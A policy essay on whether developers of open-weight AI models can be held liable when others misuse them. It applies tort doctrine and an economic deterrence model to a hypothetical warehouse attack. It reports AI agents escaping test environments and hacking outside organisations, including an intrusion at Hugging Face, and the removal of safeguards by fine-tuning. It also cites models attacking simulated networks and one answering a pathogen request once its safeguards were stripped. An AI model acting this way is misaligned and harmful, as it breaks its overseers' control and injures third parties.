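Hosted models did more damage that summer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and hacked outside organisations, though some were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing. An incident like Meta's could also happen with an open-weight model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts that the testing company Irregular misconfigured an exercise, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered an outside company's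 internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, four weeks after it started selling access to the model.

When MacCarthy wrote on 13 August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy says this plan should not excuse Meta from testing the new version as rigorously as the old one. The plan is a reason to test 1.2 more rigorously, because Meta can fix or switch off the hosted version 1.1 but could not fix or switch off downloaded copies of 1.2.

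### Why it is hard to identify the model

Suppose Dunn's investigators recover the program that switched off the warehouse's cooling. Code does not normally contain the name of the model that wrote it, and Crane could have written parts by hand. Alder has no record of what Crane did, and Crane could have disabled any identifying mark in the model's output, as De Gregorio points out.

Even if the code resembles the work of Alder's model, the resemblance doesn't show which version wrote it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Brook's derivative might write the same program as the original or another modifier's derivative. The difference matters to Alder because it could argue that its own version would have refused to write the code.

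Attackers also mix models. The attacker in Zhuhai relied on DeepSeek for the automated attacks but had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had tried American coding tools. Artex users can change models without changing the rest of their setup. When several models contribute to one attack, it may not be possible to say clearly which of them caused the harm, and courts have their own rules for such cases.

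Unit 42 could name the model in its case because the attacker's software, Hermes Agent, accidentally exposed the attacker's files. The software was told to start a file server and opened it in the attacker's home directory, where anyone could see configuration files, passwords for online services, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 still found no record of what the attacker had done with OpenAI's coding tool. The FBI's information about DeepSeek's popularity also comes from installations that analysts could examine. More careful attackers may prefer other models or run them on private machines, and would be missing from these figures.

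The public record therefore probably understates the harm done with downloaded models, though nobody can say by how much. It also overrepresents hosted models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs and can report the incidents they find. The developer of an open-weight model might never learn of a similar incident.

### How capable are open-weight models becoming?

The harms so far reflect what open-weight models could do in 2026 or earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones on two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what software does without its source code. The other uses simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. The main simulation, a corporate network with about 20 machines, has 32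 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February, and it matched a closed model from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI therefore estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range, four to eight months, for AI capabilities generally.

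Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards and performed better than GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it jointly with AISI, and CAISI (2026) published these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Score on a test of writing working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |

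Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times in ten. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But on the Chrome test, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. The simulated network has no defenders watching it and was built with a path for the attacker to find.

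Price affects which models attackers choose. AISI puts the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 with either of the two closed models it priced, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with either closed model. The security firm TeamT5 says in The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* that Kimi K3 is still too expensive for attackers. That fits the FBI's finding that cheap Flash models dominate, and suggests the strongest open-weight model at a given time may not do the most harm.

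AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved AISI's hardest simulation, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If those models are closed, as the leaders in AISI's tests have consistently been, and if the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, models of similar ability could be available to download by about the middle of 2027. Defenders have until then to fix their systems. The developers of the next open-weight models will decide what to publish during the same months, and the threat of liability can't change the outcome after that.

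In biology, open-weight models may already be close to closed ones on written tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that in OpenAI's own testing, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, adding that he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Neither result shows that an untrained person could do the laboratory work, which is much harder to learn from text.

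### How much harm do open weights add?

Defenders of open release argue that the right measure is marginal risk, not total harm. Zhang defines marginal risk as how much a model adds to the risk from what is already available. If Crane could have shut down the warehouse just as easily with a hosted model or ordinary hacking tools, then Alder's decision to publish made little difference to Dunn.

The record on cyberattacks offers considerable support for this argument. The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In Unit 42's case, the manual attacks succeeded and the automated ones failed. Closed models also carried out the break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models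 are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens by reporting that people had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

But an old kind of attack can do more harm if it becomes cheap enough. The NCSC also found that these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people do, at little cost. When attackers had to search by hand, a company with a forgotten password on an obscure server might have escaped notice for years. Cheap models make it worthwhile to check every server, so the number of victims can rise. Open weights are one reason the models are cheap, though illegal resale of closed models would presumably grow if open ones disappeared.

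The argument is much weaker for abuse imagery. A company that hosts an image generator can refuse requests, ban users and report them, so closed services are a poor substitute for open-weight models. People who want this material have evidently preferred modified open-weight models, and most of the harm done with those models probably counts as added harm.

Measuring marginal risk also requires a baseline, and Zhang notes that agreeing on one is often difficult. The baseline changes with every release. Once GLM-5.2 was public, Moonshot could say that Kimi K3 added only the difference between step 11 and step 17 on the simulated network, and the next developer can compare its model with Kimi K3. Each developer might truthfully tell a court that its own release added little, even if the releases together had made a serious capability available to anyone.

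Any estimate of the harm from open-weight models should also subtract the harm they prevent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so they did not have to send stolen passwords to another company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The model was useful to them because it lacked the safeguards that had blocked their work, although this lack also makes open-weight models attractive to attackers.

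No mass-casualty attack is known to have involved a released model, which also supports the sceptics. This is stronger evidence than a lack of known hacking cases would be, because governments would investigate a mass-casualty attack far more thoroughly than a data breach and would probably seize the attacker's computers. They could still miss a model's involvement, but they would be less likely to. However, this evidence covers only the models that people have had time to use.

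## When would a court hold the developer liable for what someone else did with the model?

An American court could hold the developer of an open-weight model liable for a stranger's crime, most plausibly for negligence, but no court seems to have decided a case on open weights. The early suits over general-purpose AI models that Ramakrishnan lists all concern hosted services, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about anthrax, fertilizer, cars and asbestos.

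Dunn's refrigerated stock spoiled after Crane used a modified copy of Alder's model to switch off the cooling. To hold Alder liable, Dunn would have to show that Alder owed Dunn a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a factual cause of the loss. Dunn would also have to persuade the court that Crane's crime does not relieve Alder of responsibility.

### Does the developer owe strangers a duty of care?

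A developer usually has a duty of care when its model creates a risk of physical harm. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, anyone whose conduct creates such a risk ordinarily must take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan interprets this duty to include taking care not to enable a criminal to cause the harm.

*United States v. Stevens* (2008) is the case that helps Dunn most. In 2001 someone sent anthrax through the post and killed Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that poor security at a laboratory had let the killer obtain the anthrax. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. It decided only that the duty existed, so she would still have had to prove that the laboratory was careless and that its carelessness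 led to the death.

Ramakrishnan cites *Stevens* when discussing developers who let someone steal their weights. Alder gave its weights away, which could make its position worse, since handing anthrax to anyone who asks is more dangerous than failing to lock it up. But Alder's model has many harmless uses, and courts are much more lenient with people who distribute useful goods.

Shops that sell cars and guns can foresee that some customers will drive recklessly or shoot someone, but the Restatement's commentary advises judges to consider public policy before they let juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers better. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty because liability would burden the community too much. California's Supreme Court did so in 2023, when it ruled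 that employers owe no duty to keep workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their households.

Whether a court treats a model more like anthrax or more like a car probably depends on what the model can do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. A model that can design a new pathogen by itself is much closer to anthrax. Models that are good at finding software flaws fall somewhere in between, because defenders need that ability too.

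The kind of harm also matters. Dunn lost physical goods, but many victims of AI misuse lose money or privacy, or suffer distress. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the South Koreans whose personal information attackers stole might fail at this first step. People depicted in synthetic abuse imagery might also fail, unless they could bring another kind of claim.

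Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cover models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would fit an AI agent that defrauds a customer, but it fits less well when a model only gives instructions to a human criminal.

### Was publishing the model careless?

If Alder owed a duty, the jury would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done in its place. Dunn could argue that Alder should have filtered its training data, or should have tested what hostile fine-tuning could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Dunn could also argue that Alder should not have published the weights at all.

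Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, doubts that negligence can support the second argument. Weil thinks a court asks whether the defendant failed to take a precaution, and does not examine the decision to go ahead if no precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes condemn the decision itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, the court said that a company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others.

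Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, but the *Lance* standard would be hard for Dunn to meet. Because hospitals, researchers and security teams use open-weight models safely, few of these models are too harmful for anyone to use. Dunn would do better to argue that Alder should have hosted the model or given the weights only to vetted users. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more likely to find a developer negligent if it chooses the riskier kind of release without an adequate reason. Alder's inability to reverse the release would then count against it, because that was a reason to be more cautious beforehand.

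Alder could defend itself by citing the benefits of release. Ramakrishnan suggests that once capable hacking models are common, publishing another may often be socially desirable, because it helps defenders more than it adds to what attackers already have. Alder could point to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. By this reasoning, a model that was careless to publish in January might be reasonable to publish in June, after other developers have released similar ones.

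Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was negligent if a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a child to commit suicide. Dunn could not easily use this rule, because Brook's version of the model did exactly what Crane asked.

### Did the carelessness cause the loss?

Dunn first has to prove that Crane used a version of Alder's model, which may be impossible without Crane's computer. A plaintiff must also normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, so Alder could use the argument about marginal risk as a defence and say that Crane would have carried out the same attack with a different model.

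Dunn must also show that whatever made Alder's conduct careless caused the loss. If Alder's only fault was training the model to refuse too few requests, the claim should fail, because Brook would have removed stronger refusals too. If the fault was leaving hacking material in the training data, Dunn has a better argument, but needs an expert to testify that a filtered model would still have been bad at hacking after Brook retrained it. The published experiments on filtering give such an expert little to rely on, since they mostly concern biology and medicine. Causation is easiest to show if the fault was publishing the weights at all, because Brook would otherwise have had no model to modify.

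Weil considers this requirement a serious obstacle to negligence claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overlooks how often courts relax it when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if conduct was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Strong proof that the developer was careless might get the victim's case to a jury even if the evidence that a model made the difference is unclear.

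These rules help a plaintiff who suspects a particular developer and has a good case that it was careless, but they don't establish which model was used. Courts went further for people harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The plaintiffs often could not tell which company had made the pills, and in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) California's Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. That worked because the companies sold essentially the same drug. Open-weight models differ in ability and safeguards, and download counts are a poor measure of how much each model contributed to cybercrime, so courts may be unwilling to divide liability among developers in the same way.

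### Does the attacker's crime relieve the developer?

Alder would argue that Crane's deliberate crime, not the release of the model, is the legal cause of Dunn's loss. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not prevent liability if its likelihood is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Without this rule, the duty in *Stevens* would have no effect, because a laboratory could always blame the thief it was supposed to guard against.

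The rule would apply to Brook as well as Crane. Alder could hardly claim that it didn't foresee someone removing the refusals, when people have already made thousands of derivative models that way. A developer's own documents might settle what it foresaw. For instance, a plaintiff could cite OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss to show that OpenAI foresaw hostile modification, though OpenAI could cite its testing to show that it took care.

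Alder's lawyers would probably rely on *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that had made the ammonium nitrate fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that the companies could not have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' crime was therefore the legal cause of the injuries.

*Gaines-Tabb* is consistent with section 449, because the court thought the crime unforeseeable. A developer would find it harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable after the warnings that Britain's cybersecurity agency and the FBI issued in late 2026. As more criminals use open-weight models, Dunn can more easily show that Alder should have foreseen Crane's attack. But this helps Dunn less if criminals have many such models to choose from, because it is then harder to show that Crane needed Alder's.

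### Why products liability may miss an open release

Under products liability, Dunn would in some cases not have to prove that Alder was careless, but would have to prove that the model is a product, that Alder distributed it commercially, and that it was defective.

Lower courts have begun to decide whether software is a product, but they have not yet done so for downloadable weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida ruled that an AI chatbot was a product, and the parties later agreed to settle. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about the ride-hailing app Lyft. A California trial court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

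A developer that gives its model away may still be distributing it commercially. The Restatement also covers companies that provide products free to promote their use or some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that publishes a model to "commoditize the complement", which means making something cheap because people need it alongside what the company sells. For example, a firm that rents out computing power might give away models so that customers rent more computers to run them. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability arguably covers such a release, but almost certainly doesn't cover one made without a commercial motive.

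A company and a university could therefore publish equally dangerous models, and only the company would face a products liability claim. That is odd, because the victim's loss is the same either way. A negligence claim avoids this result because the duty of care doesn't depend on why the developer published the model.

Courts could close the gap by extending products liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would also make people liable who deserve it less. Suppose a developer releases a model for no commercial reason, and it gives plainly suicidal users the locations of tall buildings. A hobbyist puts the model in a free online application. Products liability normally holds everyone in the chain of distribution responsible for a defect. If the developer's lack of a commercial motive is no defence, the hobbyist's should not be either, and the hobbyist would have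 to pay for a flaw in someone else's model.

A court could make an exception for hobbyists. California's courts justify holding businesses along the chain liable partly because each may be able to make the product safer or share the cost of compensation with the others. A hobbyist can do neither. But those courts also consider whether the defendant is the only one the victim can sue, which could count against the hobbyist if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction. Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that every such exception makes the law harder to predict.

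Dunn would also struggle to show a defect. Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Gaines-Tabb* the court rejected the products claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. That test considers Crane's expectations rather than Dunn's, and a model that hacks well on request meets Crane's expectations.

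Under the main alternative test, the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. This test at least takes Dunn's interests into account. It works less well if the real complaint is that Alder tested too little, because Alder did not design the weights the way an engineer designs a brake. Failing to prove a design defect can also damage the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that the company could not have designed a vehicle negligently if the design was not defective.

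### What if someone else modified the model?

Because Brook retrained the model, Alder can also argue that the model Crane used was no longer Alder's. Courts have dealt with similar arguments from companies whose parts end up in other companies' products. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a man who had served on a US Navy ship sued the makers of its valves and pumps, including a company called Crane (unrelated to the Crane in the example). The man had died after exposure to asbestos in parts that other manufacturers supplied for the valves and pumps.

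California's Supreme Court ruled for the valve and pump makers on both strict liability and negligence. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that someone might use with theirs. But under the ruling, a manufacturer may still be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it played a substantial part in creating the harmful combination.

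Alder would have trouble with the first exception. Its model contained the hacking ability that Crane used, whereas the valves in *O'Neil* did not contain the asbestos that killed the man. Brook only removed the refusals that restrained that ability. Alder's position would be much better if Brook had added the ability, as Maiwald and colleagues did with knowledge of virus proteins, because Alder could then fairly say that the dangerous part came from the modifier.

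Ramakrishnan uses an example to show why developers should not be liable for every modification. A developer supplies its weights to a university, which agrees to fine-tune the model to diagnose rare diseases. The university does so carelessly, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

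The university example is convincing in large part because the developer knew who would receive the weights and why. Alder knew neither, but with thousands of recipients, it could be nearly certain that someone would remove the safeguards, even if it could not have guessed that Brook would. The example is a good guide for an accident at a hospital that adapted Alder's model badly, but it helps Alder much less in a case of deliberate misuse.

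Leyi Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities, its risks and the purposes it suits. Zhang would therefore assign liability according to who controlled those capabilities. Anyone who modified a model would owe their own duty of care and have to disclose risks and keep records.

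Under this approach, Brook shares responsibility but Alder may still be liable, because the attack depended both on Alder's decision about whether the model learned to hack and on Brook's decision about whether it would refuse. American tort law can hold several people liable for one loss, so a court need not decide exactly when a derivative stops being the developer's model. It could ask whether the harmful ability came from the original weights or from later training. This is harder to determine when a modifier merges several models, or when fine-tuning improves a weak existing ability.

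### What care could a court require after release?

A jury should judge Alder's decision to publish by what Alder knew, or should have known, at the time. A researcher's discovery of a dangerous flaw on day 30 does not by itself make the release on day 1 careless, but Alder may have to do something about the flaw once it knows.

The duties in *Lance v. Wyeth* range from giving warnings to withdrawing a product. A court could reasonably fault Alder for leaving the flawed version available for download on its page, but not for failing to repair copies that others already hold.

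It is harder to say whom Alder should warn. Under the Restatement, a seller's duty to warn about products already sold depends partly on whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning and whether they could act on it. Alder can't identify everyone who has a copy, but it may be able to identify likely victims. If the model has learned to disable a certain brand of cooling system, Alder could privately tell the manufacturer before announcing the flaw publicly, so that owners get some protection before people like Crane learn what the model can do.

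If Alder failed to give a warning, Dunn would still have to prove that a warning would have made a difference, though courts sometimes presume that a person would have followed an adequate one. That presumption is sensible for Dunn, or for a hospital using the model, but not for Crane. A claim that Alder failed to warn the model's users would therefore be weak when the user was the attacker.

### How far should the developer's liability go?

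Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". On this view, a company that builds a medical chatbot would be liable for the chatbot's mistakes, but the developer of the underlying model would not. The company chose the chatbot's purpose, can test whether it suits that purpose, and can monitor how patients use it.

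Ng's rule works reasonably well for businesses but leaves crime victims with little recourse, since the only implementation in Dunn's case is Crane's own use of the model. Ramakrishnan says the idea that developers should face no liability for misuse is indefensible, both as an account of existing law and as policy.

There are still practical arguments for protecting developers. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, raises the concern that jurors will wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and that insurers will refuse to cover AI companies. The richest companies could pay their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to. The post notes that legislators could grant immunity by statute. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* adds that many innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines and rocket launches, developed under limited liability. These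 arguments are relevant to what lawmakers should do, but they don't show that developers are already immune.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, rejects the assumption that people who publish something for free are immune from liability for it. Choi compares this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Ordinary tort law does not excuse careless harm because the person who caused it meant well or because the public benefits from their work. Choi concludes that the liability rule for an AI model should not depend on whether the model is open.

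*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) had already made a similar argument about ordinary open-source software, comparing it to donated food and blood. Under the common law, a person who gives away contaminated food gets no special treatment for having given it away. Legislators later gave donors limited protection. Choi is arguing against a strong consensus, and cites a review of writing on software liability that found no article that endorsed including open-source developers in a liability regime.

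The comparison with food fits accidents better than crimes. A contaminated donation directly harms the person who eats it, just as a faulty free model harms a patient whose hospital relies on it, whereas Dunn is harmed by a criminal who used the model. Choi's argument removes the defence that the model was free, but Dunn would still have to overcome Alder's arguments about duty and causation.

Software licences also commonly disclaim liability. Choi notes that courts have mostly left software harms to contract law, especially when the only loss is economic, and that this gives victims little or no remedy. A disclaimer might defeat a claim by a company that downloaded Alder's model and accepted the terms, but it should not defeat Dunn's claim, because Dunn never agreed to them.

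Ramakrishnan takes a position between Ng's and strict liability. Developers would owe a duty of reasonable care when they publish weights, but judges could narrow the duty or dismiss weak claims early where liability would deter useful releases. Of these positions, this is the most persuasive account of existing American law. But it leaves developers and victims with considerable uncertainty, because Ramakrishnan does not try to specify how far liability for misuse should extend.

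### Why California's suit against OpenAI is different

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was running the agents itself in a cybersecurity test. Nobody had downloaded its weights, and no outside criminal had directed the attack.

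The hardest problems Dunn raises therefore barely arise here. The attack has been traced to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cannot blame a criminal user or someone who modified the models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. Foreseeability here concerns what OpenAI's own agents might do under its supervision, not what a stranger might do with a copy of a model.

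Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. This is not an ordinary negligence claim for damages either. Xinhua reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27.

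OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson says the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, raises questions closer to those in Dunn's case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability. But the suit concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI also hosts, so a ruling might clarify the duty of care without deciding whether a developer is liable after it gives up control of a model.

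California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. If the state wins, OpenAI can comply by isolating its tests better and monitoring its agents more closely. A similar order could not have stopped a stranger who attacked Hugging Face with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

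## How far does the threat of damages change the decision to release?

The threat of damages can lead a developer to test a model for longer, delay it, or keep it hosted instead of releasing the weights. The threat weakens when victims can't prove whose model harmed them, or when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Both are likely with the worst harms from open-weight models.

### The best case for liability

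*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that strangers like Dunn, unlike customers hurt by a product, can't switch to a competitor, because they never bought anything. Without liability, Alder gets the benefits of publishing its model while Dunn bears the loss. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it.

Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that actually occurs, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance how strict to be. A developer that is sure its model is harmless can release it, expecting to pay little. One that has doubts can test the model for longer, and it knows better than any official which tests are worth running.

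Courts have other advantages over an agency, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. They can judge each case by the technology of the day, and an industry would find it harder to win over the courts of many states than a single regulator. Courts also usually treat compliance with regulations as a minimum, so a company has reason to do more than the rules require.

Liability also gives a company's lawyers and compliance staff a say in release decisions that businesspeople and programmers might otherwise make alone. Ramakrishnan describes a general counsel who can tell executives that thorough testing will help them in court.

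Companies in other industries respond to this threat, sometimes too strongly. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably pushed useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and cites research that attributes the revival of the American vaccine industry to legal protection for manufacturers. There is less evidence about AI developers. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models contrast frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", so the company has evidently considered the subject. But that passage is about how a model answers questions, not whether to publish its weights.

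### What a developer expects to pay

A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects the precaution to save. Before any precaution, it expects to pay:

**Expected payment = chance of harm × chance that victims identify the developer and a court holds it liable × the smaller of the damage and the developer's assets**

Suppose a developer called Alder has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. If that happens, there is a 30 per cent chance that the victims trace the harm to Alder and win their case. Alder has $5 billion. It could halve the chance of harm by filtering its training data, which would cost $50 million.

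Society should want the filtering, because it costs $50 million and cuts the expected damage from $500 million to $250 million. But without filtering, Alder expects to pay 1 per cent × 30 per cent × $5 billion, or $15 million, in damages. Filtering would save Alder only $7.5 million of that, so it declines to spend the $50 million.

| What Alder faces | Expected payment without filtering | Expected payment with filtering | Saving | Alder's choice |
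|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of liability, $5 billion in assets | $15 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | Declines |
| Certain liability, $5 billion in assets | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Declines |
| 30% chance of liability, able to pay in full | $150 million | $75 million | $75 million | Accepts |
| Certain liability, able to pay in full | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | Accepts |

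Making it easier to sue Alder would not be enough. Even if every victim won, the filtering would save Alder only half of what it costs. The filtering breaks even once the chance of liability multiplied by the amount a court could collect reaches $10 billion. A developer that was certain to lose in court would need $10 billion in assets for the filtering to pay for itself, and one with the original 30 per cent chance of losing would need about $33 billion.

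The formula leaves out some things that companies worry about. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of years of litigation can also influence a company. A developer might also not want to hurt anyone. Any of these could persuade Alder to filter its data. But executives who think a disaster is impossible will put the chance of harm at zero, so the threat of damages won't influence them, however large the sum.

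The threat of damages can also lead a developer to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Ramakrishnan observes that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published the weights than if it kept the model behind an API, which can log requests. Suppose hosting the model would halve the chance of harm to 0.5 per cent, but the API's logs would raise the chance of Alder being held liable for that harm to 80 per cent. Alder would then expect to pay $20 million if it hosted the model and $15 million if it published the weights, even though publishing them would be twice as likely to cause harm.

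A negligence rule reduces this problem, because a jury might blame Alder for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. But Dunn has to prove that Alder's model was involved before the jury can consider that choice.

### Why a larger threat achieves little after release

Suppose instead that Alder could pay the full $50 billion, but that victims would have only a 3 per cent chance of tracing the harm to Alder and winning. Filtering would cost $50 million and save Alder only $7.5 million in expected damages, so it publishes the unfiltered model. A week later the legislature makes such cases easier to prove, and the chance rises to 30 per cent. At that rate, filtering before release would have saved $75 million, more than it cost. But filtering now would save Alder nothing, because Crane can use an unfiltered copy that is already in circulation, and nothing Alder does to its own copy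 lowers the chance that someone will misuse another one.

The larger threat could still lead Alder to take down its own copy, or to warn the manufacturer of a vulnerable cooling system. It could also affect Alder's next model. But it can't give Alder another chance to decide whether to filter the first one.

Lawsuits are slow, which makes this worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that a claim can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, so courts produce few new rulings. A company that hosts its model can apply a ruling to the service it is already running, but the developer of an open-weight model has to wait for its next release.

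Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that courts may move too slowly. Because companies respond to the liability they expect, not to the awards themselves, Weil wants legislatures to set the rules before the first serious cases arise. For open weights, the rules would have to be in place before release, because a developer can't plan around a rule that doesn't exist yet.

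The threat of damages can even encourage risk-taking. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that learns it has caused a harm large enough to bankrupt it. Until the case reaches judgment, it may want to "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks that could earn enough to keep it solvent, since it has little left to lose if they go badly. For Alder, that might mean rushing out the next model.

### When the harm is larger than the developer

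The economist Steven Shavell analysed defendants like Alder in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone is judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court could award. If Alder has $5 billion, the threat of $50 billion in damages deters it no more than the threat of $5 billion. Shavell showed that such parties take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

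In Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), liability is too weak because some people who cause harm are never sued and others can't pay. The last two terms of the formula above represent these problems. Regulation is flawed because officials don't know how much risk each party poses, so they demand too much of some and too little of others. Neither is always better, and using both generally works better than relying on one.

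A rule that required filtering before publication would bind Alder even if it had little money and Dunn could never trace the attack. The same rule would waste $50 million if it applied to a developer whose model was harmless. The case for regulation is therefore strongest where the possible harm far exceeds what developers can pay and officials have a fair idea of which precautions work. The experiments on filtering suggest that knowledge of which precautions work is still patchy.

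#### Is negligence better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan argues that the choice of liability rule matters here, using the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is considerably more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage.

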